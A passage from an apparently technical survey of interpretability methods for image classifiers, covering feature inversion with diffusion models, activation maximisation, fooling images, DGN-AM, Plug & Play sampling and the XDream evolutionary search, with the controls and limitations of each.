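The 2016 generator always returns the same image for a given code, so it cannot show which details are arbitrary. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding it random noise along with the code. They pointed out that the losses would not make the generator use the noise, since each code in the training data comes with only one photograph. They left the problem open.

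Nash and colleagues solved it on small images by training a network to estimate the whole distribution p(x | φ) of images given the code, one pixel at a time, then drawing samples from it. Training with squared error is equivalent to assuming that this distribution is a Gaussian with the same spread for every pixel. Samples generated from the codes in the last hidden layer of their classifiers varied greatly in detail but kept the colours.

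They also used the distribution to estimate how much information about the image each layer retains. By far the largest loss occurred between the first two convolutional layers, even though the samples there still looked much like the originals and became visibly more varied only in later layers. The appearance of the samples is therefore a poor guide to how much information the code has lost.

Teterwak and colleagues gave their generator noise as well as class scores. When the scores were fixed, varying the noise mostly changed an object's pose, size and position. It often mirrored the picture from left to right but did not turn it upside down. They suggest that the classifiers ignore mirroring because their training data included mirrored copies. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, instead trained a reversible network to model the variation that a CNN's code leaves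 out.

### Diffusion models as inverters

Later inverters use *diffusion models*, generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built one called RCDM, which receives the code of a photograph at every step. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) summarises how to train and read it. During training, the model h gets a noisy version of a photograph together with the photograph's code s, and learns to predict the noise ε by minimising

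‖h(x + ε, s) − ε‖

Researchers can inspect a code by generating several images from it with different starting noise. They treat features that all the images share as information in the code, and discount those that vary. This shows which details can change while the code stays the same, which a single sharp image cannot show, but it does not remove the problem of the HOG colours. If nearly all photographs with a given code have green grass, so will the samples, whether or not the code encodes colour.

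Bordes and colleagues applied RCDM to the 2,048-value code at ResNet-50's last layer before the class scores. When the network had been trained with labels, the samples varied widely in background and in the style of the object, while self-supervised training, which uses no labels, gave samples that stayed close to the photograph even in the animal's pose and size. Both kinds of code retained the object's scale, the colours of the background, and whether the photograph was in colour.

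They also altered a photograph of a dog slightly to mislead the networks. Samples generated from the label-trained network's code then showed lions, while those from the self-supervised networks still showed dogs until the alteration was visible.

These comparisons are less reliable for ordinary classifiers. Bordes and colleagues computed the code of each picture RCDM generated, then ranked photographs from the 50,000-image validation set by how close their codes were to it. The photograph whose code RCDM had started from had an average rank of 1.00 for DINO, a self-supervised network, but 5.65 for the network trained on labels. RCDM's pictures therefore follow the classifier's code closely, but less exactly than they follow DINO's.

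#### FeatInv and the layout of the code

RCDM's code is an average over all positions in the last feature maps, so it no longer records explicitly what was where. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used the maps before averaging, which for ResNet50 contain 2,048 values at each position in a 7 by 7 grid. They gave an existing text-to-image diffusion model a generic prompt about image quality and trained an additional network to steer it with these maps. They inverted ResNet50, the newer CNN ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2, using 10,000 photographs for each.

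The table shows how closely the codes of the reconstructions matched those of the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows how often the original top class was among the network's top five predictions for the reconstruction, with the top-one figure in brackets. In the last column, the diffusion model received only a class name instead of a code.

| Network | Similarity of codes | Class match, full code | Class match, averaged code | Class match, class name only |
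|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 47% (22%) | 89% (68%) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 42% (18%) | 92% (71%) |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 47% (23%) | 93% (72%) |

Judged by the classifier's output, which Neukirch and colleagues call the most reliable measure of a reconstruction, a class name alone does about as well as the full code, and slightly better for ResNet50. A class match is therefore weak evidence of what else the code contains. The pictures are more informative. Those from ResNet50 had the right content and layout but often the wrong colours and textures, while those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resembled the photographs very closely, down to fine details.

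Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference between older and newer networks. Training explains at least part of that difference, since a ResNet50 trained with a more recent procedure reached a similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the original.

To reuse a network design built for maps, Neukirch and colleagues copied the averaged code to every position. RCDM, which was designed for a single list of values, recovered images much closer to the original from averaged ResNet-50 codes, so the poor results from Neukirch and colleagues' network do not show that averaging destroys most of the information.

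Diffusion is also slower than the 2015 method. Each FeatInv model took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics cards, and 10,000 reconstructions took about 12 hours on one card, or roughly 4 seconds per image.

An inverter of this kind can also show what a given part of a code controls. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's code for photographs of a bird, the indigo bunting, into three components. They reduced one component at a time to a quarter of its strength, then generated images from the original and altered codes with the same starting noise. The images differed in the sky, in the bird's head and breast, and in the branches and leaves. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* describes a similar experiment in which rotating the code predictably changed the reconstruction's colours.

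Like the test with a single fc8 unit, such experiments use codes that may not have come from any photograph. Neukirch and colleagues found that strengthening a component worked less well than weakening it, possibly because the resulting code was larger than any in the training data. They recommend developing a way to detect codes outside the range the inverter can handle.

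## Nguyen and colleagues' DGN-AM: searching a generator for the image a unit prefers

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox switched on a single class unit and their inversion network produced a blurred average, but they did not check whether this picture excited the unit. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched for pictures that did excite a chosen unit. Their method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), feeds each generated picture to the network under study and adjusts the generator's input until the unit responds strongly. It combines a search technique from 2009 with the sharper generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained using three losses.

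### Activation maximisation in pixel space

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the search. They looked for the input that gives a unit its highest activation among all inputs of a fixed size:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

If the image's size were not fixed, the activation might have no maximum. If a unit computes a weighted sum w · x, doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so the search would keep raising the contrast forever. With the size fixed, the best input for such a unit is a scaled copy of its weights. Units in higher layers have no such simple solution, so Erhan and colleagues ran the basic search from random pixels and rescaled the image after every step to the average size of the training examples.

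Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of deep network, neither of them convolutional, without labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images only 12 pixels wide. The patterns for third-layer units included corners and shapes resembling digits. Nine searches from different random pixels mostly ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because a third-layer activation is a complicated function of the pixels. They also measured how the other units in the layer responded to each pattern and found that it was mostly specific to its own unit. But the method began to fail on patches 20 pixels wide, where the searches ended in different patterns. The researchers suspected that it had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

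*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the idea to a CNN trained on ImageNet. Because this network had learned from labels, Simonyan and colleagues knew which output unit belonged to which class. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty and maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S is the class score. For a linear score w · x, the derivative w − 2λx is zero at x = w/(2λ), which is again a scaled copy of the weights. They started from an image of zeros, which stands for the average training photograph because the network subtracts that average from its input. The results contained recognisable pieces of the class, such as dogs' faces or foxes' ears, often several times in one image.

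### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated Simonyan and colleagues' search on CaffeNet, but maximised the class probability instead of the score. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, but CaffeNet assigned them to the chosen class with a probability of 99.99%. Penalising large pixel values made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the probabilities.

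They also produced such images without derivatives, using an evolutionary algorithm. It stores the best image for each of the 1,000 classes, picks one at random, alters it, and stores the new version for every class in which it beats the current best. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the median probability was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second version produced each image with a small network that calculates a pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to give symmetrical and repetitive patterns. Its median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for photographs.

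The patterns contained features associated with their classes. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often slightly lowered the probability of the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune concluded that CNNs tend to learn small and medium-sized features of objects rather than their global structure. Some of the patterns also worked on a second network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a 22-layer CNN, gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet.

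Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, and assigns classes even to regions of image space that contain no photographs. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region but far from any photograph of a starfish. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could assign such an image a low probability. Activation maximisation uses a natural image prior as a rough substitute for p(x).

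### Hand-written priors

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggested that earlier pictures had looked so unnatural because the priors were too weak. They corrected the image after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

The function r could combine four corrections:

- It shrinks all pixel values slightly, which prevents a few extreme values from dominating.
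- It blurs the image, which removes fine-grained noise.
- It sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero.
- It sets the pixels that contribute least to the activation to zero, estimating each contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its derivative.

The last two corrections clear areas that the unit does not depend on. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four whose pictures they found recognisable. For most of their published pictures, they used a combination with very slight shrinking, a blur every fourth step and no clearing of pixels.

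They tentatively trace the noise to conv1, where the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A conv2 unit that draws on both kinds therefore needs larger weights for the fine ones. The backward pass multiplies by those same weights, so it favours fine patterns in the pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, instead point to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the derivatives.

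Even with these simple priors, synthesised pictures could show features absent from Zeiler and Fergus's displays. The nine images that most strongly activated one conv5 feature map all showed dogs' faces. But when Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at a flowered blanket, the map responded to the flowers too. Flowers were partly visible in the synthesised pictures, but not in the nine photographs or their deconvnet projections.

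Other researchers penalised total variation, shifted the image randomly between steps, compared small patches with patches of real photographs, or started from an average of training photographs. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* notes that most of these priors affect only local properties such as smoothness and colour. Many pictures for "bell pepper" still had several pieces of pepper scattered over the image. This might be because the network had learned only the shiny green skin, but the search could also be responsible, since adding another patch of skin raises the activation more easily than completing a whole pepper.

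### Reasons for synthesising images

Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons for synthesising images that excite a unit, even though collecting photographs that do so is simpler and the photographs always look natural. A researcher may not know what data a network was trained on and so may have no suitable collection. Even a large collection may lack the most informative image. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, we cannot tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. If an image synthesised for the lawn mower unit contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to the grass as context.

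The argument assumes that something appears in the image only if it raises the activation. This is plausible for the dumbbell pictures that Google researchers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka had synthesised in *Inceptionism* (2015), all of which included part of a muscular arm. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior only made the image's statistics resemble those of natural images, for instance by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, so the arms are good evidence about the network.

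The lawn mower example is weaker, because its prior is a generator trained on photographs, some of which show lawn mowers on grass.

### The DGN-AM algorithm

DGN-AM searches for a code instead of an image. In the standard version it works as follows:

1. Take a generator G that turns CaffeNet's fc6 codes into images, and the network that contains the unit of interest. Keep the weights of both fixed.
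2. Start from a random code y, a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Generate the image G(y), run the network on it, and record the unit's activation a(G(y)).
4. Send the derivative of the activation back to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code in the direction that increases a(G(y)) − 0.005‖y‖.
6. Clip every entry to the range from 0 to 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that fc6 unit's activation over the validation photographs.
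7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, then display the final image.

The code only determines which image the generator produces. The activation always comes from running the network on that image, so an image with a high activation does excite the unit.

Step 4 uses the chain rule. The derivative for code entry k is

∂a/∂yₖ = Σₚ (∂a/∂xₚ)(∂xₚ/∂yₖ)

where the sum runs over all pixel values xₚ. Suppose that raising one entry by 1 brightens 100 neighbouring pixels by 0.2 each. If the activation rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness in any of those pixels, the derivative for the entry is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. If the pixel derivatives instead alternate between 0.5 and −0.5, they cancel and the entry's derivative is zero. A search in pixel space would follow the alternating derivatives and produce fine-grained noise. DGN-AM can produce that noise only if some change of the code makes the generator draw it.

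The penalty is weak, lowering the objective by only 1 for a code with a norm of 200. Clipping matters more, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it substantially improved the images. If an entry has a standard deviation of 2, for example, the search resets a value of 7.1 to 6 and a value of −0.4 to 0. The lower limit is zero because the ReLU never produces negative activations.

Clipping treats each entry separately, so it can't exclude a combination of values that no photograph would produce. Nguyen and colleagues called clipping a primitive prior and planned to replace it with a learned one. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* later did this.

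### Codes from different layers

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained to invert conv3, conv5, fc6 and fc7. The search usually produced many copies of the same fragment with the two convolutional codes, and much more coherent objects with fc6 and fc7. The fc6 generator gave the best pictures.

DGN-AM produces better images with fc6 codes than with convolutional codes, whereas inversion gives better reconstructions from lower layers. An inverted code comes from a photograph, so its values already fit together across the image. DGN-AM has to create the whole code. Each value in a convolutional code describes only a small region, and the search adjusts each region without information about the rest, so it has no way to fix in advance whether the picture contains one robin or four. An fc6 unit receives input from the whole image, and the fc6 code can represent the number, size and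 position of objects, so one change to the code affects the whole picture consistently.

The target network does not correct the repetition, perhaps because a class unit responds about equally to one copy of an object and to several. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's flamingo reconstructions, images with several birds had nearly the same class scores as the photograph with one.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that realistic images may be harder to find in the space of conv3 codes because it is so large. Each code has 64,896 values, about 16 times as many as fc6. The two explanations could both be true, and the researchers did not run an experiment to separate them.

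### Other networks and hidden units

Nguyen and colleagues trained their generator on CaffeNet's codes for ImageNet photographs. Training a new generator for every network would take a lot of computation, so they tested this one on four other networks.

| Network visualised | Training data | Quality of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet for scenes | MIT Places: 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of place | good |
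| Heavily modified CaffeNet for actions | 13,320 videos of 101 human activities | recognisable but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet, 22 layers | ImageNet | worse than for CaffeNet |
| ResNet-50, 50 layers | ImageNet | worse than for GoogLeNet |

Changing only the training data did little harm to the pictures, but they got worse as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are also much deeper, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the derivatives may deteriorate through so many layers.

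A worse picture does not indicate a worse network, since GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 give worse pictures than CaffeNet but classify ImageNet photographs more accurately. Comparisons are safer when the architecture stays the same. During CaffeNet's training, the pictures became clearer as accuracy rose, at least for the first 200,000 iterations. A CaffeNet trained on a tenth of ImageNet gave worse but still recognisable pictures, and it classified 20.2% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the one trained on the full dataset.

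Hidden units are a harder test for DGN-AM because they often respond to textures or parts of objects, while the generator was trained to produce complete photographs. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images for CaffeNet's hidden units with those from their earlier method, which penalised total variation and started from averages of real photographs. For a given unit, images from the two methods often showed the same preferred feature, and DGN-AM's colours and textures looked more realistic.

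Human and animal faces were the exception, because DGN-AM drew them poorly for units in several layers. The older method did show what those units respond to, so the problem is probably in the generator. Without the older method's pictures, a researcher could easily have concluded that these units respond to nothing in particular.

For the scene network, Nguyen and colleagues compared their synthesised pictures with labels written by people. Earlier researchers had covered parts of photographs to find the region that excited each hidden unit, then asked people to name what the regions had in common. The pictures agreed with the labels and sometimes added to them. For example, one unit labelled as responding to television screens also responded to the people on the screen.

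### The video network and frame order

Nguyen and colleagues' most convincing application of DGN-AM was to a network that classifies human activities in videos. They could then check what they had learned about the network without using DGN-AM. The network combines a CNN, which processes each frame, with a recurrent network, which processes the frames in sequence and could therefore use their order.

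Nguyen and colleagues synthesised a 160-frame video for each of the 101 output units of a video-classification network. The frames showed sensible content, but the transitions between them were not smooth. To check whether the method was at fault, they shuffled the frames of real videos and ran the network on them. The classifications did not change substantially, so the network was largely ignoring frame order.

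They don't give a figure for how often the classification stayed the same. But the evidence comes from real videos and does not depend on the generator.

### Controls for the generator's contribution

Most DGN-AM pictures come without such a check, so it matters how much of each picture reflects the unit. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of codes, the same CaffeNet units gave repeated fragments with one generator and whole objects with another, which shows that coherence depends on the generator. They nonetheless took the coherent objects in their pictures as evidence against the idea that CNNs ignore global structure, a hypothesis three of them had proposed in 2014.

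#### Shuffled, recoloured and blurred classes

To test whether the generator supplies the structure, they trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the normal ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of the same photographs. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them at random. For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

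Nguyen and colleagues visualised all three networks with the same generator, trained only on unaltered photographs. Images for units of normal classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colours. Images for units of altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network.

The generator was the same in every case, so the differences must come from the units. The experiment rules out the possibility that the generator makes everything look like a good photograph. Pictures from different stages of CaffeNet's training also support this. The picture for "swimming trunks" first showed people against a blue ocean, and changed to the garment itself only at around 300,000 iterations.

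The networks with 2,000 classes, however, had to distinguish a normal brambling (a type of finch) from one whose quarters were in the wrong order, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier never has to do. The arrangement of the parts was often the main difference between the two classes, so the training rewarded units that responded to it.

The control therefore shows that when a unit depends strongly on a property, the picture reflects that property. Interpreting a DGN-AM picture requires the converse, that a property visible in the picture matters to the unit. The search could produce a whole brambling even for a unit that would respond just as strongly to a scrambled one. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith later found that AlexNet's classifications follow texture more often than shape, which also makes it risky to infer from coherent pictures that the class units depend on global shape.

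#### Canonical and other photographs

The pictures for many class units showed a complete, typical object, but others did not. Those for dogs, for example, often showed patches of fur instead of a four-legged animal. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs. They chose five classes whose pictures were not typical and split each in two, moving all the canonical photographs, such as those showing an entire school bus, into a new class. They enlarged each of the resulting ten classes to about 1,300 images by adding altered copies, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

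The units for the new classes gave canonical pictures, including a whole bus with wheels and windows and a terrier standing on its feet. The units for the remaining photographs gave pictures like the earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many of the original training photographs were canonical:

| Picture not canonical | Share of canonical photographs | Picture often canonical | Share of canonical photographs |
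|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The percentages fit the explanation, though cup and joystick differ by only one point and fall on opposite sides. The new classes also made the test easier. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 photographs, so 2% of the school bus photographs is about 26. A unit trained on altered copies of 26 similar photographs is likely to respond to something very specific.

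The results suggest that a missing leg is not necessarily an error of the method. They also show that a single picture cannot represent a class whose photographs vary widely. Repeating the search from other random codes helps only a little because, according to the survey, DGN-AM's pictures vary little and resemble the photographs that excite the unit most.

Nguyen and colleagues got more variety by exciting two units at once. They maximised the sum of the two activations minus a penalty for the difference between them. Without the penalty, the unit that was easier to excite dominated the image. Combining "prison" with "candles" gave a prison at night, which searching with the "prison" unit alone had not produced.

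#### Copies of training photographs

A generator trained on ImageNet might reproduce its training photographs. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues searched the training photographs of the same class for the closest match to each image in a sample of synthesised images. They measured closeness both in the pixels and in the codes of all eight CaffeNet layers.

They found no evidence of copying, but they judged the results by eye, as with the other controls, and checked only for copies of whole images. A generator that copies no single photograph can still reproduce features common to its training photographs, such as the grass under lawn mowers.

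### Details the unit may not need

Grass could get into the picture without exciting the unit. Suppose that raising one code entry draws a mower together with the grass beneath it. If the mower's pixels raise the activation by 3 and the grass lowers it by 0.5, the entry's derivative is 2.5, because the chain rule adds the two effects. The search therefore raises the entry, and grass appears although the unit would respond more strongly without it.

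With 4,096 entries to adjust, the search may find another change that removes the grass and keeps the mower. That is less likely if the grass has no effect on the activation, because the derivative then doesn't push the search towards or away from grass. The generator will tend to draw whatever usually accompanies a mower. To find out whether the unit responds to grass, one could replace the grass with another background and measure the activation again. Nguyen and colleagues report no such test.

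The way Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings adds to the uncertainty. They tried random values for the penalty weight, the learning rate and the number of iterations, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. This makes sense if the aim is to produce pictures that people can interpret. But they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated the unit and how recognisable it was, so choosing settings by appearance favours images that look like photographs, whether or not they activate the unit more than the rejected ones.

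A picture may also leave out what distinguishes a unit from similar ones. DGN-AM normally maximises the class score, and an image that raises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to also raise the score for "impala", another antelope. The pictures for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, as were the photographs that most activated the two units. When Nguyen and colleagues instead maximised the softmax probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes, they obtained distinctive patterns for the two elephants. They regarded these results as preliminary and left interpreting the patterns to future work.

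#### Olah and colleagues' objection to learned priors

Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that this uncertainty affects every learned prior. They arranged visualisation methods by the strength of their priors, from a search without any prior, which produces fooling images, to a search through real photographs. A stronger prior makes the images more realistic and more relevant to how the network is used in practice, but they may also mislead by including things that merely tend to occur together.

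DGN-AM is close to the photorealistic end of the range of visualisation methods. Olah and colleagues say that learned priors produce the most photorealistic pictures, but warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. They think the main advantage of synthesising images is that it separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that only accompany them. A generator reduces this advantage by adding familiar surroundings.

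Their own method uses no trained generator. It shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can keep exciting the unit. It also represents the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and scales the frequencies so that fine patterns do not dominate. The pictures look less like photographs than DGN-AM's, but the prior contains no information about what usually surrounds an object.

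A single picture is unreliable even with a weak prior. For one GoogLeNet unit, the method produced the top of a dog's head with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues added a term that made several pictures for the same unit differ, some had no eyes and showed mostly the texture of fur. They checked this against photographs that excited the unit and found dogs, but also a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

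## Later ways of searching a generator: sampling, evolution, text prompts and diffusion

Repeating DGN-AM's search gives little variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the search produced close-ups of a single plant with two or three flower heads against a green background, although photographs of cardoons vary far more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues tried to get more variety by sampling images instead of searching for the best one.

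### Sampling with a learned prior

The samples should come from the distribution of images x given that their class y is c, so that likely images turn up often and unlikely ones rarely. Bayes' rule splits it into two factors:

p(x | y = c) ∝ p(x) p(y = c | x)

The classifier supplies the second factor, and a natural image prior has to supply the first. The method starts from a random image and repeats the step

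x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

- The *prior* term (ε₁) moves the image towards a more typical photograph, whatever it shows.
- The *condition* term (ε₂) moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class c. For a hidden unit, the activation replaces the class probability.
- The *noise* term (ε₃) adds a small random change, so that the search keeps moving instead of settling on one image.

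Older methods correspond to particular settings of the three multipliers. With (0, 1, 0), there is no prior and no noise, and the rule produces fooling images. A penalty on large pixel values amounts to a Gaussian prior, with settings (λ, 1, 0). DGN-AM has these settings too, but it changes the generator's code h instead of the pixels:

h ← (1 − λ)h + ε₂ ∂log C(G(h))/∂h

where G is the generator and C is the classifier's output for class c. The factor 1 − λ, which shrinks the code a little at every step, is the only prior on codes in this rule.

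#### The denoiser as a prior

Nguyen and colleagues obtained a better prior from a denoising autoencoder, a network R that learns to remove noise from its input. If the noise has a small variance σ², then

∂log p(h)/∂h ≈ (R(h) − h) / σ²

Subtracting a code from its denoised version thus gives a direction towards more probable codes. Suppose a code entry h follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The derivative of log p is then −h/4, which is −0.75 at h = 3. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 4/4.01, which turns 3 into about 2.9925. Dividing the change of −0.0075 by the noise variance, 0.01, gives about −0.75, which matches the derivative.

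They tried several versions. A denoiser for whole images modelled photographs poorly, and the search moved slowly. A separate seven-layer denoiser for fc6 codes gave images much like DGN-AM's. The best version needs no additional network. It turns the code into an image with G, runs AlexNet on that image and uses the resulting fc6 code as the denoised one. If the search reaches a code that no photograph produces, G may still produce a realistic image, and the fc6 code of that image moves the search back towards codes that photographs do produce.

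The best pictures came from ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. A larger ε₁ gave generic pictures that no longer showed the class. The noise term is practically zero, so it adds little variety. Nguyen and colleagues report that this version differs from DGN-AM only in its learned prior, and that the prior makes the search move between different images much faster.

They chose these settings by trial and error and judged the variety of the samples mostly by eye, after discarding samples with a class probability below 0.97. The share of samples showing a particular kind of image is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share among photographs of the class.

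#### Several pictures of one unit

Sampling can show how varied the images that excite a unit are, which DGN-AM does badly. Nguyen and colleagues sampled images for unit 196 of AlexNet's conv5, which earlier researchers had described as a face detector. The samples included many kinds of human faces and dogs' faces. Others barely resembled a face, such as the windows of a house or something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The label "face detector" is therefore too narrow for this unit.

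The update rule has separate terms for realism and the unit's activation, but their effects mix in the picture. The condition term also passes through the generator, so setting ε₁ to zero would remove the learned prior on codes but leave the generator's influence in place. The method has two learned priors where DGN-AM has one, so more of the picture comes from sources other than the unit. The variety of samples partly makes up for this. If the background changes from sample to sample while the activation stays high, the activation does not depend on any particular one of those backgrounds. Something that appears in every sample, such as grass under a lawn mower, could still come from a learned prior.

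Searching with a learned prior can still produce fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images that fit a given caption. The images differed sensibly between a red car and a blue car, but the search failed for "people" and "giraffe", which are not categories in the generator's training data. Some images were unrecognisable even though the captioning network gave the requested caption a high score.

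### An untrained generator

While Nguyen's group was developing DGN-AM, Despraz, Gomez and colleagues independently built a similar system and applied it to VGG-16 (*Towards a Better Understanding of Deep Neural Networks Representations*, 2017). In one version, they connected an untrained generator with random weights to the classifier and adjusted more than 5.2 million generator weights until the output activated the chosen class unit. In the other, they trained the generator on ImageNet photographs of dogs, froze it, and adjusted only 3,200 input values.

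Both versions minimised

−a(c) + λ Σ a(j) + R

where a(c) is the activation of the chosen class unit, the sum covers the units of all other classes, and R is a penalty that prevents extreme values. They replaced the softmax with ReLUs, so another class stops affecting the search once its activation reaches zero. The sum discourages features that the class shares with others, which DGN-AM's usual objective does not.

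The untrained generator produced recognisable features of most classes, but the colours were unrealistic and the same pattern repeated over the whole image. The researchers attribute the repetition partly to the large amount of noise they added to the generator's input. The generator trained on dogs gave more natural colours and a clearer layout, including for classes other than dogs. Its pictures were blurred, as expected after training on squared pixel error.

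Pictures of hidden filters became more complex in deeper layers, as in earlier work. Those for the 9th layer showed straight lines and uniform colours, and some for the 26th showed recognisable eyes, ears, hands or clothes.

Several class pictures showed things that accompany the object. The pictures for "crib" and "cradle" showed a baby, "miniskirt" showed bare legs, and "harmonica" showed arms and fingers. "Tench", a fish, also showed fingers, because many training photographs show an angler holding the fish.

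The untrained generator is useful because it has no information about which things usually appear together in photographs. If it draws fingers around a harmonica, they must come from the classifier's response. The researchers saw the biases with both generators, but more clearly with the pretrained one. Pretraining may only have made the fingers easier to recognise, or it may have added to them. The dog's face in the pictures for "muzzle" is the least convincing example of bias, since the pretrained generator was trained only on photographs of dogs.

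Despraz and colleagues judged all of this by eye and did not measure the activation with the fingers removed. Their comparison still offers a simple control for any method that uses a trained generator, which is to repeat the search with an untrained one.

### Evolution without a backward pass

All the searches described so far, except the evolutionary algorithm that produced fooling images, require the derivative of the activation with respect to the pixels, and computing it requires the weights of the network under study. Nobody has such weights for a living brain, so neuroscientists can only show an animal an image and measure how strongly a neuron responds.

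XDream needs nothing more than this response. It searches the codes of Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 generator, the same kind that DGN-AM uses, with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 20 random codes and turn each into an image.
2. Show the images to the neuron or unit and record one number for each, its response.
3. Make 20 new codes, by combining codes that scored well and adding small random changes.
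4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The generator makes this practical, because the search has to adjust only the 4,096 entries of a code instead of every pixel value.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, applied the method to the visual cortex of awake macaque monkeys. The evolved images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. The researchers could also predict a neuron's response to a new image from how similar that image was to the evolved ones. This is stronger evidence than the high responses alone, because it applies to images outside the search.

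#### Tests on CNN units

Recording time is short in animal experiments, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on CNN units. They limited each search to 10,000 images, a realistic number for an animal experiment, and compared the result with the responses to 1.43 million ImageNet photographs.

CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit had an activation of 30.67 for the best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, 40.55 for the best photograph in the whole collection, and 72.42 for the evolved image. Evolved images also typically produced higher activations than the best photograph in 100 units from each of four CaffeNet layers. The same was true of a CaffeNet trained on scenes and of five much deeper networks, except in the early layers of two of them.

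DGN-AM's pictures were worse on networks less like CaffeNet. Xiao and Kreiman tested different networks and measured activation rather than appearance, but they found that a generator built on CaffeNet's codes can still produce images that strongly excite units in very different networks. So even when DGN-AM produces an unattractive picture for a unit, the generator may still be able to produce what the unit responds to.

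A real neuron's response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next. Xiao and Kreiman imitated this by treating each activation as the average rate of a random process that produces spikes, a neuron's electrical pulses. With only about five spikes for a good image, XDream still found images better than any photograph for around half of the units in all the tested layers except fc8. Two other search algorithms beat the genetic algorithm on the upper layers without noise, but one of them, which estimated the derivative from small changes to the code, often failed when there was noise.

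Searches that started from different random codes reached similar activations and produced similar but not identical images. When Xiao and Kreiman blended the codes of two such images from fc6 or fc8, the image halfway between them excited the unit less than either original. The images that excite a unit strongly may therefore form separate groups, or one group with a complicated shape. Either way, averaging the results of several searches would give a misleading picture of the unit.

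Xiao and Kreiman warn that even a varied set of images that strongly activate a neuron does not characterise it, because the set does not separate the features required for a strong response from those that are tolerated or only provide context. XDream has an advantage here over methods that show only the final image, because every search leaves a record of thousands of related images and their measured responses, including weak ones.

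#### One neuron and two generators

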